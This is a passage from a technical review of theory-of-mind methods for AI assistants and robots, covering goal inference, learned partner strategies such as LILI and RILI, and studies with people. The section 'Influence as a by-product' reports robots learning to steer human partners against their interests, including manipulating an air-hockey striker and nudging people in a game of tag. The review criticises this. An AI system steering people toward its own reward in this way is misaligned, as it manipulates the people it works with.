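Many systems keep their hypotheses from one step to the next and only update the weights. Jha and colleagues instead draw a completely new set at every step and weight it against everything observed so far, so a goal missing from the sample at step 5 can enter at step 6. They found that this worked better, because the recognition networks' proposals improve greatly as they see more behaviour. However, the planner must re-evaluate the whole history for each new hypothesis.

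### Construction and driving

The first test was a game called Construction, played with ten blocks on a 20-by-20 grid. Alice, a level-0 agent, wants to put two particular blocks next to each other. Bob, a level-1 agent, wants either to help or to hinder her. With 45 possible pairs of blocks and two possible goals for Bob, there are 90 joint hypotheses. A level-2 observer watches both agents and infers Bob's goal after every step. The recognition network proposed goals for Alice, and the observer always considered both of Bob's.

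In 100 test episodes, the observer was about as accurate with six hypotheses as exact inference was with all 90. With six random proposals, it was much less accurate. A ToMnet trained to infer Bob's goal directly also did poorly, improving more slowly during an episode and levelling off at a lower accuracy.

The recognition network identified Alice's goal only about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing. Jha and colleagues conclude that the network need not be very accurate as long as its proposals are better than random. But if it gives Alice's true goal a probability of 17 per cent, six independent draws will include that goal only about two times in three. The observer probably did well because it only had to infer Bob's goal, and a partly correct proposal about Alice's goal can be enough for that. If Alice wants the yellow and teal blocks together and the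 network proposes yellow and red, the observer can still infer that Bob is taking the yellow block away from her. An assistant that had to fetch Alice's second block would need both colours to be right.

Using more than six hypotheses hardly changed accuracy, but it brought the observer's probabilities closer to those of exact inference, which matters for an assistant that has to decide whether to ask a question. In one episode, Bob picked up a block that Alice needed, which could have been the start of helping or hindering her. The observer became less certain at that point, then more certain again as Bob's later moves made it clearer that he was hindering her.

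The second test simulated cars at an intersection. Each driver wants to go straight, turn left or turn right, and cannot see cars outside the field of view or behind a building or another car. At each step, a driver accelerates, brakes, steers left or right, or honks to warn someone. The observer predicts a car's next action. To predict a honk, it has to infer that the driver thinks another driver has not noticed a nearby car.

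Here, nine hypotheses did about as well as the 72 needed for exact inference. A ToMnet trained to predict actions became sharply less accurate late in the episodes, when the cars were close together and had to coordinate, and it never correctly predicted a honk. The researchers trained all the networks on scenes with three attentive drivers, then tested them on scenes with four cars and on scenes with three cars, one of which had an inattentive driver. The hybrid was still clearly better than ToMnet and random proposals in both cases.

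The planner therefore evaluated one fifteenth of the hypotheses in Construction and one eighth in the driving task. The reduction in running time will be smaller, because the networks also take time to run and the system redraws its sample at every step. Generating the training data also requires simulating nested reasoners, so the method saves computation overall only if the observer is used often enough.

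### Goals and relationships from moving shapes

Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021) used a planner and a physics engine to generate *PHASE*, a data set of 500 animations in which two agents move around a flat world with walls, objects and coloured landmarks. An agent may want to reach a landmark, move an object to one, approach or avoid the other agent, or help or hinder it. Agents also differ in strength, so one that fails to move an object may be too weak or may not want to move it.

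The inference method *SIMPLE* proposes a combination of goals, relationship and strengths, simulates what agents with those properties would do, and compares the simulation with the animation. Only the proposed strengths come from a neural network, which is small. A hand-written rule favours goals that an agent has reached or moved towards, and the relationship is chosen at random. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 100 test videos, 80 of which had layouts absent from the training videos.

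| Method | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| People (most common answer) | 97.0 | 99 |
| SIMPLE | 87.0 | 88 |
| Graph network | 48.5 | 61 |
| Two-level LSTM | 40.5 | 77 |

The two networks had only 320 training videos, so the results give little indication of how well the networks would do with much more data. SIMPLE started with the simulator that had produced the videos.

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested SIMPLE again with 200 new participants. Individual participants identified 78 per cent of the goals on average. The earlier figure of 97 per cent was higher because it combined many people's answers, which removes individual mistakes. SIMPLE was more accurate than both a newer graph network and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model that accepts video. Its probabilities for goals had a correlation of 0.82 with the distribution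 of people's answers. It did worst when both agents wanted the same object in different places, identifying 59 per cent of goals correctly, compared with 76 per cent for people. The object hardly moves once both agents are pulling on it, so many pairs of goals fit the video about equally well.

SIMPLE keeps 15 hypotheses and revises each of them six times. For each revision, it finds a stretch of the video that the simulation fits badly and proposes a new hypothesis based on that stretch. The *Metropolis–Hastings* algorithm then decides whether the new hypothesis replaces the old one. In the standard version for such proposals, the probability of acceptance is

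min(1, [P(new) × q(old)] / [P(old) × q(new)])

where P is the prior times the likelihood. Dividing by q(new) has the same purpose as in the importance weight. Both papers on SIMPLE print this rule with the two q terms swapped, which would reinforce the proposals' preferences instead of cancelling them. With the poor network at the fork, the long-run probability of A would be 0.42 instead of 0.8. This may only be a misprint, but if the program uses the same rule, SIMPLE's probabilities do not approach the posterior, however long it runs.

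The method is also slow because it needs about 100 simulations per video, and in each simulation the planner runs 1,000 trial searches to choose a single action. Ying and colleagues suggest training a network to reproduce SIMPLE's posteriors, as Baker and colleagues had suggested for their own model.

### A helper in a simulated home

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) uses the hybrid approach in an assistant that acts on its inferences. In a simulated apartment, a main agent sets the table, loads the dishwasher, stocks the fridge, prepares a meal or gets snacks, with 661 possible goals in all. The assistant watches and tries to speed up the work.

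The goal network proposes 20 goals using only the initial and current states of the apartment. It does not use the sequence in between because its training episodes show the main agent working alone, and a helper changes that sequence. For each proposed goal, a planner predicts the main agent's next 15 steps. The helper discards a goal when the main agent does something that is not in the plan for that goal, and draws 20 new goals when none are left or the 15 steps are over.

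The helper treats all surviving proposals as equally likely instead of applying importance weights, so any bias in the network's proposals remains in the result. Suppose the poor network at the fork makes 100 proposals, 30 for A and 70 for B, and the planner predicts a step to the left 80 per cent of the time for A and 20 per cent for B. After a step to the left, 24 proposals for A and 14 for B survive, which gives A a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.8. Weighting each surviving proposal by 1/q, where q is the network's probability of proposing that goal, would correct this.

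The helper makes good use of the remaining uncertainty. It considers intermediate steps as well as final goals, and gives each one a value:

value = chance that it is needed × steps saved − helper's own steps − disturbance to the home

The published formula also has a constant in front of each term. For example, suppose all 20 proposals include plates, with 12 for the kitchen table and 8 for the coffee table. If putting a plate on the right table saves ten steps, putting it on the kitchen table has an expected benefit of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Handing the plate to the main agent might save only eight steps, but it helps under every proposal, so its expected benefit is 8. If the other terms are equal, the helper will hand over the plate. An assistant can sometimes avoid both a risky guess and a question by choosing an action that suits all the likely goals.

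NOPA saved more time than the alternatives across 100 test episodes in two unfamiliar apartments. Removing the planner's check on the proposals or replacing the network with random proposals made it worse. Using several proposals instead of the single most likely goal helped most when the network had trained on only 300 episodes rather than 6,000. When the helper did not put unneeded objects back, it caused 11 per cent more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

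In another 40 trials, one of ten people controlled the main agent. The methods ranked in the same order as before, and NOPA's performance with people did not differ significantly from its performance with the simulated agent (p = 0.40). This is encouraging, but a comparison based on ten episodes could easily miss a moderate difference. The experimenters also assigned the participants' goals, so the trials did not test whether NOPA can infer goals that people choose themselves.

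### The behaviour model behind the weights

An explicit planner makes an inference easier to inspect. A developer can list the proposed goals and see the probability the planner assigns to the target's actions under each. If the right goal is missing, the developer can add it by hand, and the planner can score it without retraining. The average weight, which is 0.5 at the fork, estimates the probability of the observed actions under the whole model. An unusually low average means that none of the proposed goals explains the behaviour well, but it does not show whether a goal is missing or the behaviour model is wrong.

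The weights only move the network's estimate towards the planner's answer. The network may have learned a correct probability from recordings of real people, but if the planner assumes too high a β, the weights can replace it with an overconfident one.

The tests of these systems mostly avoid this problem. In Construction, Alice and Bob use the same planners that the observer assumes. SIMPLE inverts the simulator that made the animations, and NOPA's planner also controls the simulated main agent. The comparisons with ToMnet and other networks therefore show how valuable a correct behaviour model is, but not how the hybrids would compare if the model were wrong. To check whether their simulated agents seemed human, Netanyahu and colleagues had viewers rate how likely people would be to behave the same way. The simulated agents averaged 3.98 out of 5, and agents controlled by real people averaged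 4.06. Agents with similar ratings can still make different errors, however.

Recent systems use language models to avoid writing the behaviour model by hand. *AutoToM* proposes a model of the agent and adjusts it repeatedly before inverting it. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, then assesses how well each prediction matches what the person did. These assessments replace the planner's likelihoods, so no separate planner can correct the language model if it is wrong about how people act.

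Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, represent an agent's behaviour with programs instead of goals. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, such as "patrol the grid clockwise", and then weights them using Bayes' rule. Each program assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides ε equally among the others, so one unexpected step doesn't rule it out. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, each wrong prediction reduces a program's weight by a factor of 45 relative to a correct one.

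ROTE predicted people's next actions in a version of Construction about as accurately as other people did, and more accurately than *AutoToM* and a ToMnet-like network. The task suited ROTE because the experimenters had asked participants to act out simple scripts. When ROTE reused its programs in a new layout, it was less accurate than in the original layout but still more accurate than the alternatives.

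Programs can represent habits that inference based on rational planning would mistake for preferences. But Jha and colleagues say that ROTE predicts only actions, not the beliefs and goals that theory-of-mind systems traditionally infer. If someone always carries toys to the chairs, a program can predict where the next toy will go, but an assistant still could not determine whether the person wants the toys on the chairs or would be just as happy with them in a box.

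## Learned partner strategies for robots and teammates

A robot that repeatedly meets the same partner can adapt without inferring a goal, a belief or a program. For example, a robot defending one end of an air hockey table needs to know where the striker will aim, but not why. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method based on this idea, called LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent). LILI represents the partner's current behavior as a *latent strategy*, a list of eight numbers with no preassigned meaning.

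### From one round to the next

LILI divides time into rounds, such as one shot in air hockey. The partner keeps to one strategy during a round and may change it afterwards in response to what the robot did. The robot can't observe the strategy. It records only its own states, actions and rewards from each round, which together make up its experience τ.

An encoder uses the experience of one round to predict the partner's strategy in the next:

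z_i = E(τ_(i−1))

Nobody can label the true strategies, so Xie and colleagues train the encoder together with a decoder. The decoder receives z_i and the robot's state and action at some step of round i, and predicts the robot's next state and reward. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

sum over rounds i and steps t of log P(next state, reward | state, action, z_i)

ToMnet's embeddings must help predict what the target will do, while LILI's latent strategy must help predict what will happen to the robot.

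The robot's policy then chooses each action from the current state and z_i. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains the policy to maximise the total reward over all rounds:

sum over rounds i of γ^i × expected reward in round i

The same algorithm also adjusts the encoder, so the eight numbers come to include whatever helps to predict the robot's future rewards.

### A hidden target and an air hockey table

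In the simplest simulation, the robot is a point that has to reach a hidden target on a circle. Between rounds, the target moves about 11 degrees clockwise if the robot ended the last round inside the circle, and the same distance anticlockwise if it ended outside. The robot can locate the target only through its reward, which falls with distance from the target. The best earlier method assumed that the robot's behaviour had no effect on the target, and learned to wait at the centre of the circle. LILI learned to find the target, with a final average reward of −0.72, compared with −0.54 for a robot that knew the target's position and about −5 for soft actor-critic without a latent strategy.

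LILI still earned a reward of −1.72 when the random variation in the target's steps was as large as the steps themselves. Its reward fell to −4.49, little better than without a latent strategy, when the target responded to the majority of the last 11 rounds instead of the last one. Xie and colleagues expect people to react to short histories, because human memory and reasoning are limited.

The air hockey experiment used two robot arms. The striker aimed left, middle or right, always away from where the other arm had last blocked. The blocking arm stopped 18 per cent of shots when it moved at random. When trained with soft actor-critic alone, it learned to defend one half of the table and stopped 44 per cent of the last 100 shots, while with LILI it stopped 91 per cent.

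One expert human player also took 40 shots against each method after ten minutes of practice, aiming away from the last block as the robot striker had done. Soft actor-critic blocked 18 shots, and a version of LILI that maximises the reward of each round separately blocked 29. The researchers had planned to test full LILI with ten or more people, but the pandemic restricted access to the laboratory, and a pilot showed that full LILI was too brittle to play against a person.

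### What the latent strategy leaves out

The decoder's loss contains only the robot's own states and rewards, so z only has to hold information that helps predict them. If two partners give the robot the same probabilities of next states and rewards, whatever it does, the decoder predicts equally well whether or not z differs between them. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to distinguish the partners, even if they want different things. For example, one striker may aim left because she wants to win, and another because he is practising that shot and doesn't mind whether it goes in, but the robot needs the same z to block both.

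The encoder must also separate partners who pursue the same goal in different ways. Two strikers who both want to score need different values of z if one aims left and the other aims right. The partner's reward function matters only through its effect on the robot's experience, and z need not contain it in any recoverable form. Xie and colleagues present this as an advantage because their robot can adapt to a partner, and even influence one, without recovering the partner's reward.

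If the robot's reward measured how satisfied the partner was, z would have to reflect the partner's preferences. But the robot would then need a measurement of satisfaction throughout its training, and an assistant has to infer preferences because it has no such measurement.

### Partners who react in different ways

LILI assumes that every partner changes strategy by the same rule. But people differ, and one person may react differently from one day to the next. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) therefore gives the encoder the last four rounds instead of one, because several rounds show how the partner responds to the robot as well as what the partner did. RILI's decoder predicts only the robot's rewards, not its next states, so z has to hold even less about the partner than in LILI.

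During training, the robot played with three simulated partners, one at a time. After each round there was a 1 per cent chance that another partner would take over, without any signal to the robot. RILI earned more reward on average than LILI in all three simulated tasks, which were finding a target on a circle, overtaking a car and reaching for the same object as the partner.

To adapt quickly to a new partner, a variant called RILI-Transfer keeps the policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then selects 10 to 80 varied past trajectories, predicts the reward of each with the new partner, and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. This saves time because the robot does not have to relearn how to push blocks across a table, but it also limits the robot to things it has done before. Parekh and colleagues point out that the method may fail with a partner for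 whom none of the old behaviours work.

Two of the three researchers developed the method further in a second paper. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, separate what the partner is doing now from how the partner changes:

z_i = strategy encoder(τ_i)

p = dynamics encoder(z_i, z_(i−1), z_(i−2), z_(i−3))

z_(i+1) = predictor(p, z_i, τ_i)

As before, all the networks learn by predicting the robot's rewards. Suppose two people each take a red block from the table. One is working through the blocks in order, and the other always takes the block furthest from the robot's last choice. They have the same z in this round but need different values of p, because they will choose differently in the next. Even p describes only how a person reacts, not why, so it would be the same for someone who works through the blocks in order because she likes it and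 someone who does so because the experimenter asked him to.

The dynamics encoder and the predictor also output standard deviations, which the policy receives as inputs. A robot that is unsure which block its partner will take can therefore learn to reach for the middle of the table. These standard deviations measure uncertainty about the partner's next strategy, not about what the partner wants.

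In a simulation with about 300 different partners, this version earned nearly as much reward as a robot that knew the partner's position, while LILI did no better than soft actor-critic alone. The researchers also asked people online how they would evade the robot, and built four new simulated partners from the answers. With these partners, rewards dropped at first, then recovered over 1,000 rounds of further learning.

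Parekh and Losey also derive a limit on the robot's cost with new partners, where cost is the negative of its reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − δ,

cost with new partners ≤ cost with N known partners + √[(KL + log(2√N / δ)) / 2N]

KL measures how far the distribution of the latent numbers diverges from a standard bell curve. With δ = 0.05 and KL = 0, the most favourable case, the added term is 0.49 for 10 known partners, 0.26 for 40 and 0.06 for 1,000. A manufacturer would need to test a robot with very many people before the guarantee became useful, and even then it would cover only people drawn from the same population.

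The guarantee may also not hold at all. Its theorem requires the divergence to account for everything learned from the known partners, but here it covers only the latent numbers, not the policy's weights, which were also trained on those partners. In simulations with 10 to 40 known partners, the robot's cost did stay below the limit.

### Three studies with people

In the first study, by Parekh and colleagues, 18 people each built 35 towers with a robot arm. The robot pushed four coloured blocks towards the person, some closer than others, and the person stacked them. The robot received the highest reward when the person built one particular tower, which the experimenters never revealed. They asked six people to build from the top down, six from the middle outwards and six from the ends inwards. The robot had trained with simulated versions of only the first two groups. RILI-Transfer learned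 to space out the blocks so that people in all three groups built towers close to the one it was rewarded for. SILI, a variant of LILI that also encourages the partner to keep to one strategy, often left all the blocks at a similar distance, so people stacked them more or less at random.

The difference in the last five rounds was significant (p < 0.001), but the reported degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers counted each of the 90 rounds as a separate observation. Each combination of the two methods and three groups had about three people.

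In the second study, by Parekh and Losey, 22 people played a computer game of tag. A participant hid somewhere on a circle, and the robot, which had no earlier training, tried to reach the hiding place. In early trials people always moved to the point opposite the robot, so the researchers limited each move to a quarter of the circle to get more varied behaviour. Over 15,000 rounds, RILI caught people 37 per cent more often than LILI did.

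The third study used a real robot that had trained with three kinds of simulated partner. Eleven people each played 30 rounds with RILI and 30 with LILI. In each round, the person chose one of five blocks, and the robot then tried to choose the same one. The robot never observed the person's choice, but its reward at each step was the negative distance between its hand and that block. Rewards at several positions are enough to locate the block, so z could hold that location.

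LILI reached for the middle block 87 per cent of the time, although people chose it in only 34 per cent of their rounds with LILI. RILI spread its choices much as people did, and it matched more blocks than LILI with 10 of the 11 participants.

Both papers report very small p-values. The test statistic is 12.8 in the tag study and 3.9 in the block-matching study, but with one value per participant it could not exceed about 4.1 for the 22 people who played tag or about 2.9 for the 11 who matched blocks. The researchers must have treated rounds by the same person as independent, which exaggerates the significance. The block-matching result is still significant. If the two methods were equally good, a split as uneven as 10 to 1 would occur in about one in 85 studies.

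RILI can therefore adapt to real people within about 30 rounds in a simple task, given suitable training. None of the studies measured what the participants wanted. The experimenters told people how to build or asked them to keep to a pattern, so a robot had little personal preference to discover.

### Influence as a by-product

A robot trained with LILI can learn to influence its partner without an explicit reward for doing so, because LILI maximizes total reward over several rounds and the robot's behaviour in one round can affect the partner's strategy in the next.

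The air hockey rules show how this works. The blocking robot earned 1 for each block and another 1 if the shot was on the left. Suppose the striker has just aimed at the middle. The robot can block from slightly to the right of the puck or slightly to the left, and earns 1 either way. If it blocks from the right, the striker's rule is to aim left next, and blocking that shot earns 2. If it blocks from the left, the striker aims right, and the next block earns only 1. With γ = 0.9, the two options are worth

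1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

over these two rounds. A robot that maximises the reward of each round separately has no reason to choose between them.

The experimental results matched this calculation. The striker aimed left, middle and right about equally often against the version of LILI that treats rounds separately, but aimed left in 41 per cent of rounds against full LILI. The maximum possible was about 50 per cent, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. Xie and colleagues report that full LILI blocked with the edges of its paddle, which made it fail when people's shots were slightly off. The robot probably learned to use the edges because it steered the striker by standing to one side of the puck.

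People can be influenced too, as in the tower task. In the game of tag, the robot started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it earned more when people hid there. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI, which worked against them because they were trying to avoid being caught. The evidence is thin, though, because if all 22 participants played about equally long, each played some 680 rounds, and the last 1,000 rounds came from only two people.

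The researchers present influence as a benefit. Xie and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that gains a speeding driver's trust so it can later slow the driver down near roadworks. They describe their robots as trapping a target and manipulating a striker, and count both as successes. They and the RILI researchers discuss only technical limitations, such as brittle policies, the number of rounds needed for training, and partners unlike those in training. None of the three papers discusses whether people would object to being steered or what harm steering them could do.

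The objective is concerning because it contains only the robot's reward. A car rewarded for shortening its passenger's journey could use the same algorithm to teach other drivers to give way. Their inconvenience wouldn't affect the objective unless it reduced the car's reward. Adding the partner's reward to the objective would help, but designers would first have to know that reward, and the latent strategy doesn't include it.

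Influence also makes preferences harder to infer later. People who built towers with RILI-Transfer tended to build the one the robot was rewarded for. An observer that inferred the builders' preferences from these towers, without considering how the robot had placed the blocks, would mistake the robot's goal for the builders' own. To avoid this mistake, an agent that acts while observing others has to include its own behaviour in its model of the target.

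### Theory-of-mind networks inside teammates

Some newer designs give an acting agent a network that predicts its teammates in more detail. *ToMCAT* and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* both use the cooking game Overcooked. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated battles between teams. The agents in the three papers differ in what they predict and whom they learn from.

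| Design | What it predicts about a partner | Whose behaviour it trains on | People took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToMCAT* | Next action, the sign of each reward weight, features of later behaviour | Simulated cooks with seven reward functions, in 21 pairs | No |
| *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation* | The probability of each of 44 intentions | Ten simulated cooks in most tests | No |
| *MetaMind* | A goal and a belief, each as a vector | The agent's own | No |

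*ToMCAT* comes closest to predicting a reward function, because it learns to predict the signs of the teammate's reward weights, which the simulator supplies as training labels. A sign shows only whether the teammate likes something, dislikes it or is indifferent. One simulated cook has a weight of 10 for putting an onion in a pot and 0.1 for picking one up. The network outputs "positive" for both, so an assistant could not tell which matters more to the cook.

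The agent's planner receives the character and mental-state embeddings and the agent's own reward weights, but it does not receive these signs either. It produces a plan for both cooks by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The next table gives the average number of soups served per 200-step episode, with and without four past episodes of the teammate.

| What the planner receives | With past episodes | Without past episodes |
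|---|---|---|
| Neither reward weights nor embeddings | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Its own reward weights | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Its own reward weights and both embeddings | 1.18 | 0.63 |

The embeddings helped a great deal when the agent had past episodes to learn from, although two cooks that had trained together still served 2.1 soups. Without past episodes, the agent had to build the character embedding from the current episode. The probability it gave to the teammate's true reward profile rose during the episode to 0.89 on average, but it served no more soups than an agent without embeddings. Identifying a teammate's preferences fairly well was not enough for good cooperation. The researchers suggest this is because the planner always had four past episodes in training and never learned to work with fewer.

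*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation* avoids planning by choosing among ready-made policies. The researchers first group the training partners by how well they cooperate with each other's teammates. For two pairs of cooks, A and B, the similarity is

similarity = total score of the two mixed pairs / total score of the two original pairs

If the original pairs score 100 and 80, and the mixed pairs score 60 and 30, the similarity is 90 / 180 = 0.5. An algorithm groups similar partners, and reinforcement learning then trains one specialist policy for each group.

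One network learns to predict intentions across all groups of partners, and each of the others learns to predict them for a single group. When the agent meets a new partner, it adds up how far each group network's predictions diverge from the general network's, and uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total. In six of seven kitchens, this method did at least as well with ten new simulated cooks as a single policy trained on all partners. It did so in all seven when the cooks had a limited view.

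The agent uses the intentions mainly to recognise which group a partner belongs to. Its average score was only slightly lower when the researchers replaced the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, such as moving left. The groups depend on the team's score, much as LILI's latent strategy depends on the robot's reward. The researchers had given the simulated cooks different private rewards to make them behave differently, but two cooks with different rewards belong to the same group if the same teammate suits both. An agent that knows a cook's group can therefore choose a helpful policy in the kitchen, but it can infer little about what the cook would want elsewhere.

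Like Wantlin and colleagues' robots, a *MetaMind* agent learns to infer goals from its own behaviour. It also trains a second network to infer beliefs, and it needs no other agents to learn from. It then applies both networks to its teammates. Wang and colleagues report that *MetaMind*'s win rate was 54 per cent higher than that of earlier decentralised methods when training time was limited.

They acknowledge that several mental states can explain the same behaviour, and add a check they call self-reflection. The agent feeds the inferred goal and belief into its own policy, and training penalises any difference between the resulting actions and the original ones. This rules out explanations that would not have produced the behaviour, but it can't distinguish between two that would. For example, if the nearest object is red, someone who wants red and someone who dislikes long walks would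 both go to it.

The check also relies on the agent's own policy. If a robot arm moves to the mirror image of its goal, an agent that goes straight to its own goals would wrongly accept the mirror image as the arm's goal.

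## From simulated agents to real people

Most theory-of-mind networks learn from simulated agents because recordings of people are scarce and don't come with labels for what the person wanted or believed. A simulator can include a consistent mistake, such as a robot arm always moving to the mirror image of its goal. But people make many kinds of mistakes, for reasons that change, and no simulator contains them all.

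### How people differ from simulated agents

Each agent ToMnet observed had a fixed reward function, but people change their goals, sometimes within minutes. In *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task*, Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied people who searched a damaged building in Minecraft and treated the victims they found. Players could treat the critically injured first or treat victims as they came across them, and this preference tended to change with time and with how close a victim was.

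An observer that assumes a fixed goal is slow to detect such changes. Suppose that, as at the fork, each choice is four times as likely under one goal as under the other. After ten choices that suggest goal A, the odds in favour of A are about a million to one. If the person then switches to goal B, the observer needs ten choices that suggest B to return to even odds. An observer that allows a 5 per cent chance of a switch before each choice never gives A a probability above about 0.98, and two choices that suggest B lower that probability to 0.43. A network could learn this rule, but only if some agents in its training population change goals.

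People also act from habit, and an inverse planner can mistake a habit for a preference. Jha and colleagues give the example of someone stepping onto a pedestrian crossing, whose next few steps are easy to predict without knowing their destination or beliefs.

Human errors depend on the situation, while the Boltzmann model usually has the same β everywhere. Straub and colleagues cite evidence that perceptual errors grow in proportion to the quantity someone is judging, and that movement errors grow with the force used. People may also have expectations that don't fit the task, and may avoid things the experimenter did not penalize, such as effort. The same person can therefore look careful in one task and careless in another, even with the same goals.

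Finally, people know things that an observer has no record of. A simulator's designer decides what its agents can know, but a person may have learned something relevant years before the recording began. *Explicit Modelling of Theory of Mind for Belief Prediction* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) tries to recover some of this knowledge by giving a network each person's gaze and body language along with video of the scene. Gaze can indicate that someone has looked at a drawer, but not that a colleague told them yesterday what was in it.

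### Substitutes for the missing labels

A simulator stores its agents' rewards and beliefs, but researchers who study people have to find substitutes. They can assign a goal by offering points or giving instructions, but the label then describes the assigned goal, and a participant may misunderstand it or care about something else. They can also ask participants about their beliefs during the task. Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) did this in *MindCraft*, recording what pairs of people working together in Minecraft believed about the world and about each other. Such records are useful evidence, although people can misreport a belief or form one only because someone asked.

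Labels can also come from the behaviour itself. Oguntola and colleagues, who studied a similar Minecraft rescue mission, had no record of what players intended at each moment, so they created training labels in these steps:

1. Take a moment from a recording and estimate the player's beliefs about the building with a fixed rule.
2. Draw a possible destination at random from the doors and victims, with probabilities inversely proportional to their distance.
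3. Use a route-finding algorithm to work out which action would take the player there.
4. Train a network on many such examples to infer the destination from the beliefs and the action.
5. Apply this network to the player's real actions, and combine its answers with the place the player went next, if the recording shows it.

The labels therefore contain the researchers' assumptions about people. In step 2, for instance, a victim two squares away is five times as likely to be the destination as one ten squares away. The researchers evaluated the final network against where players went, so its accuracy measures how well it forecasts movements, although the paper calls its output an intention.

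### Three levels of success

Researchers report success with people in different senses, which are worth keeping apart:

- *Predicting actions:* the network's forecasts agree with what people do.
- *Matching observers:* the network makes the same judgements about a target as people who watch that target.
- *Transfer:* the wants, beliefs or costs that the network infers from a person in one task correctly predict what the same person does in another task, where they have different effects.

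The food-truck model and SIMPLE closely matched observers' judgments, and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark similarly compares models with infants' expectations. But the observers in those studies judged animated shapes, and people can be wrong about a real person they watch. An assistant needs transfer most, because its help changes the situation, for example when it carries objects to someone who used to take the nearest one.

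### Rescuers in a damaged building

In Jain and colleagues' study, the building had 26 areas and 20 victims, five of them critically injured. Eight people each completed three missions of up to 15 minutes, with the damage in different places each time, and the researchers obtained 18 complete recordings. This was too little data to train a network, so they built simulated rescuers. They started from a purely efficient rescuer and used a small pilot study to make it more like a person. People in the pilot chose their next destination roughly according to a Boltzmann distribution, planned in terms of rooms rather than single steps, and mixed long-term plans with greedy exploration of nearby areas.

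The researchers trained one network on the simulated rescuers to recognise the treatment strategy and another to predict which area the rescuer would enter next, then tested both on the real recordings. They compared them with a program of hand-written rules and with 50 people who watched the recordings. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Predictor | Treatment strategy | Next area |
|---|---|---|
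| Human observers | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| Networks trained on simulated rescuers | 70.7 | 67.0 |
| Hand-written rules | 98.8 | 68.5 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the programs outperform people. The comparison is rough, because the observers answered questions about ten selected decisions per recording, while the programs had to predict every relevant decision. Matching human observers is also a doubtful aim for an assistant, because a network that agreed perfectly with these observers would have been wrong about the treatment strategy in a third of cases.

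The rules probably did better on strategy because they check for the behaviour that defines it, such as walking past a lightly injured victim. The network had to learn which behaviour indicates each strategy from simulated rescuers, and was 28 percentage points less accurate. Jain and colleagues don't report its accuracy on simulated rescuers, so its lower accuracy could be due to differences between simulated and real people or to the network learning the task poorly.

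When predicting the next area a person would visit, the network came within two points of the rules without a map. It learned which areas are connected from the sequences in which people visited them, knowledge that would be useless in another building. The network predicted the actions of new people in a familiar place, but the study did not test whether it could do so in a new one.

Oguntola and colleagues trained on recordings of people instead, and their best network reached 84 per cent. Their task was easier, so this result doesn't show that human data are better than simulated data. The network made a new prediction every half second while the player was on the way to a door or victim, and the researchers scored the most frequent one. Many of these predictions came when the player was already close. The researchers also set aside a fifth of the recordings for testing but didn't say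 whether they kept each person's recordings together. If some players contributed several missions, the network may have trained on other missions by people it was tested on.

*Using Features at Multiple Temporal and Spatial Resolutions to Predict Human Behavior* (2022) takes a different approach to the same kind of mission, combining a detailed record of whether the player's last few actions brought them closer to each possible goal with a coarse record of their earlier behaviour. This could help with players who change goals, because their recent actions can point to a new goal while the longer history still shows their habits.

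### People acting out scripts

Jha and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison between simulated agents and people. They wrote ten scripts for the Construction game, such as patrolling the edge of the grid or carrying a green block to a corner, and had programs carry them out. They also asked ten people to act out their own interpretation of each script for 30 steps, without seeing the code. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method correctly predicted the next actions, up to ten steps ahead. It gives each method's best result across several language models.

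| Method | Programs following the scripts | People acting out the scripts |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52 | 33 |
| Language model that predicts actions directly | 34 | 18 |
| *AutoToM* | 20 | 16 |

With six possible actions, random guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time. Of these methods, only ROTE predicted people clearly better than this, and its accuracy was more than a third lower for people than for the programs. People interpret an instruction in different ways and carry it out less regularly. The game had a small grid and simple instructions, and the gap in accuracy would probably be larger for people pursuing their own goals.

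ROTE roughly matched the accuracy of 25 people, although they had first watched three other recordings of the same player and ROTE had not. It was better than the human predictors on some scripts with repetitive movements, such as walking in an L shape, but worse on goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The goal-directed tasks matter more for an assistant because the person wants a result that someone else could help bring about.

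The comparison between ROTE and people measured accuracy, so it doesn't establish that ROTE makes the same predictions as human observers. Two predictors can be right equally often and still disagree about most individual cases. The test of ROTE's programs in a new layout used only the scripted agents.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderately flexible programs fit people's behaviour better than strict ones, because people don't always follow a script in the same way. The multi-step results hardly support this conclusion. With the same language model, accuracy was 29.6 per cent with little imposed structure, 31.0 per cent with a moderate amount and 30.4 per cent with a strict format. These differences are smaller than the standard errors.

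### Points for friends and relatives

In most of these studies, the experimenters decided what the participants should want. ToMnet+, Chuang and colleagues' adaptation of ToMnet, uses rewards based on participants' own relationships. Twelve people each named four close friends or relatives and rated how much support they got from each. They then played a game on a 12-by-12 grid, where they earned points for reaching one of these people, in proportion to the rating, and lost one point for each step.

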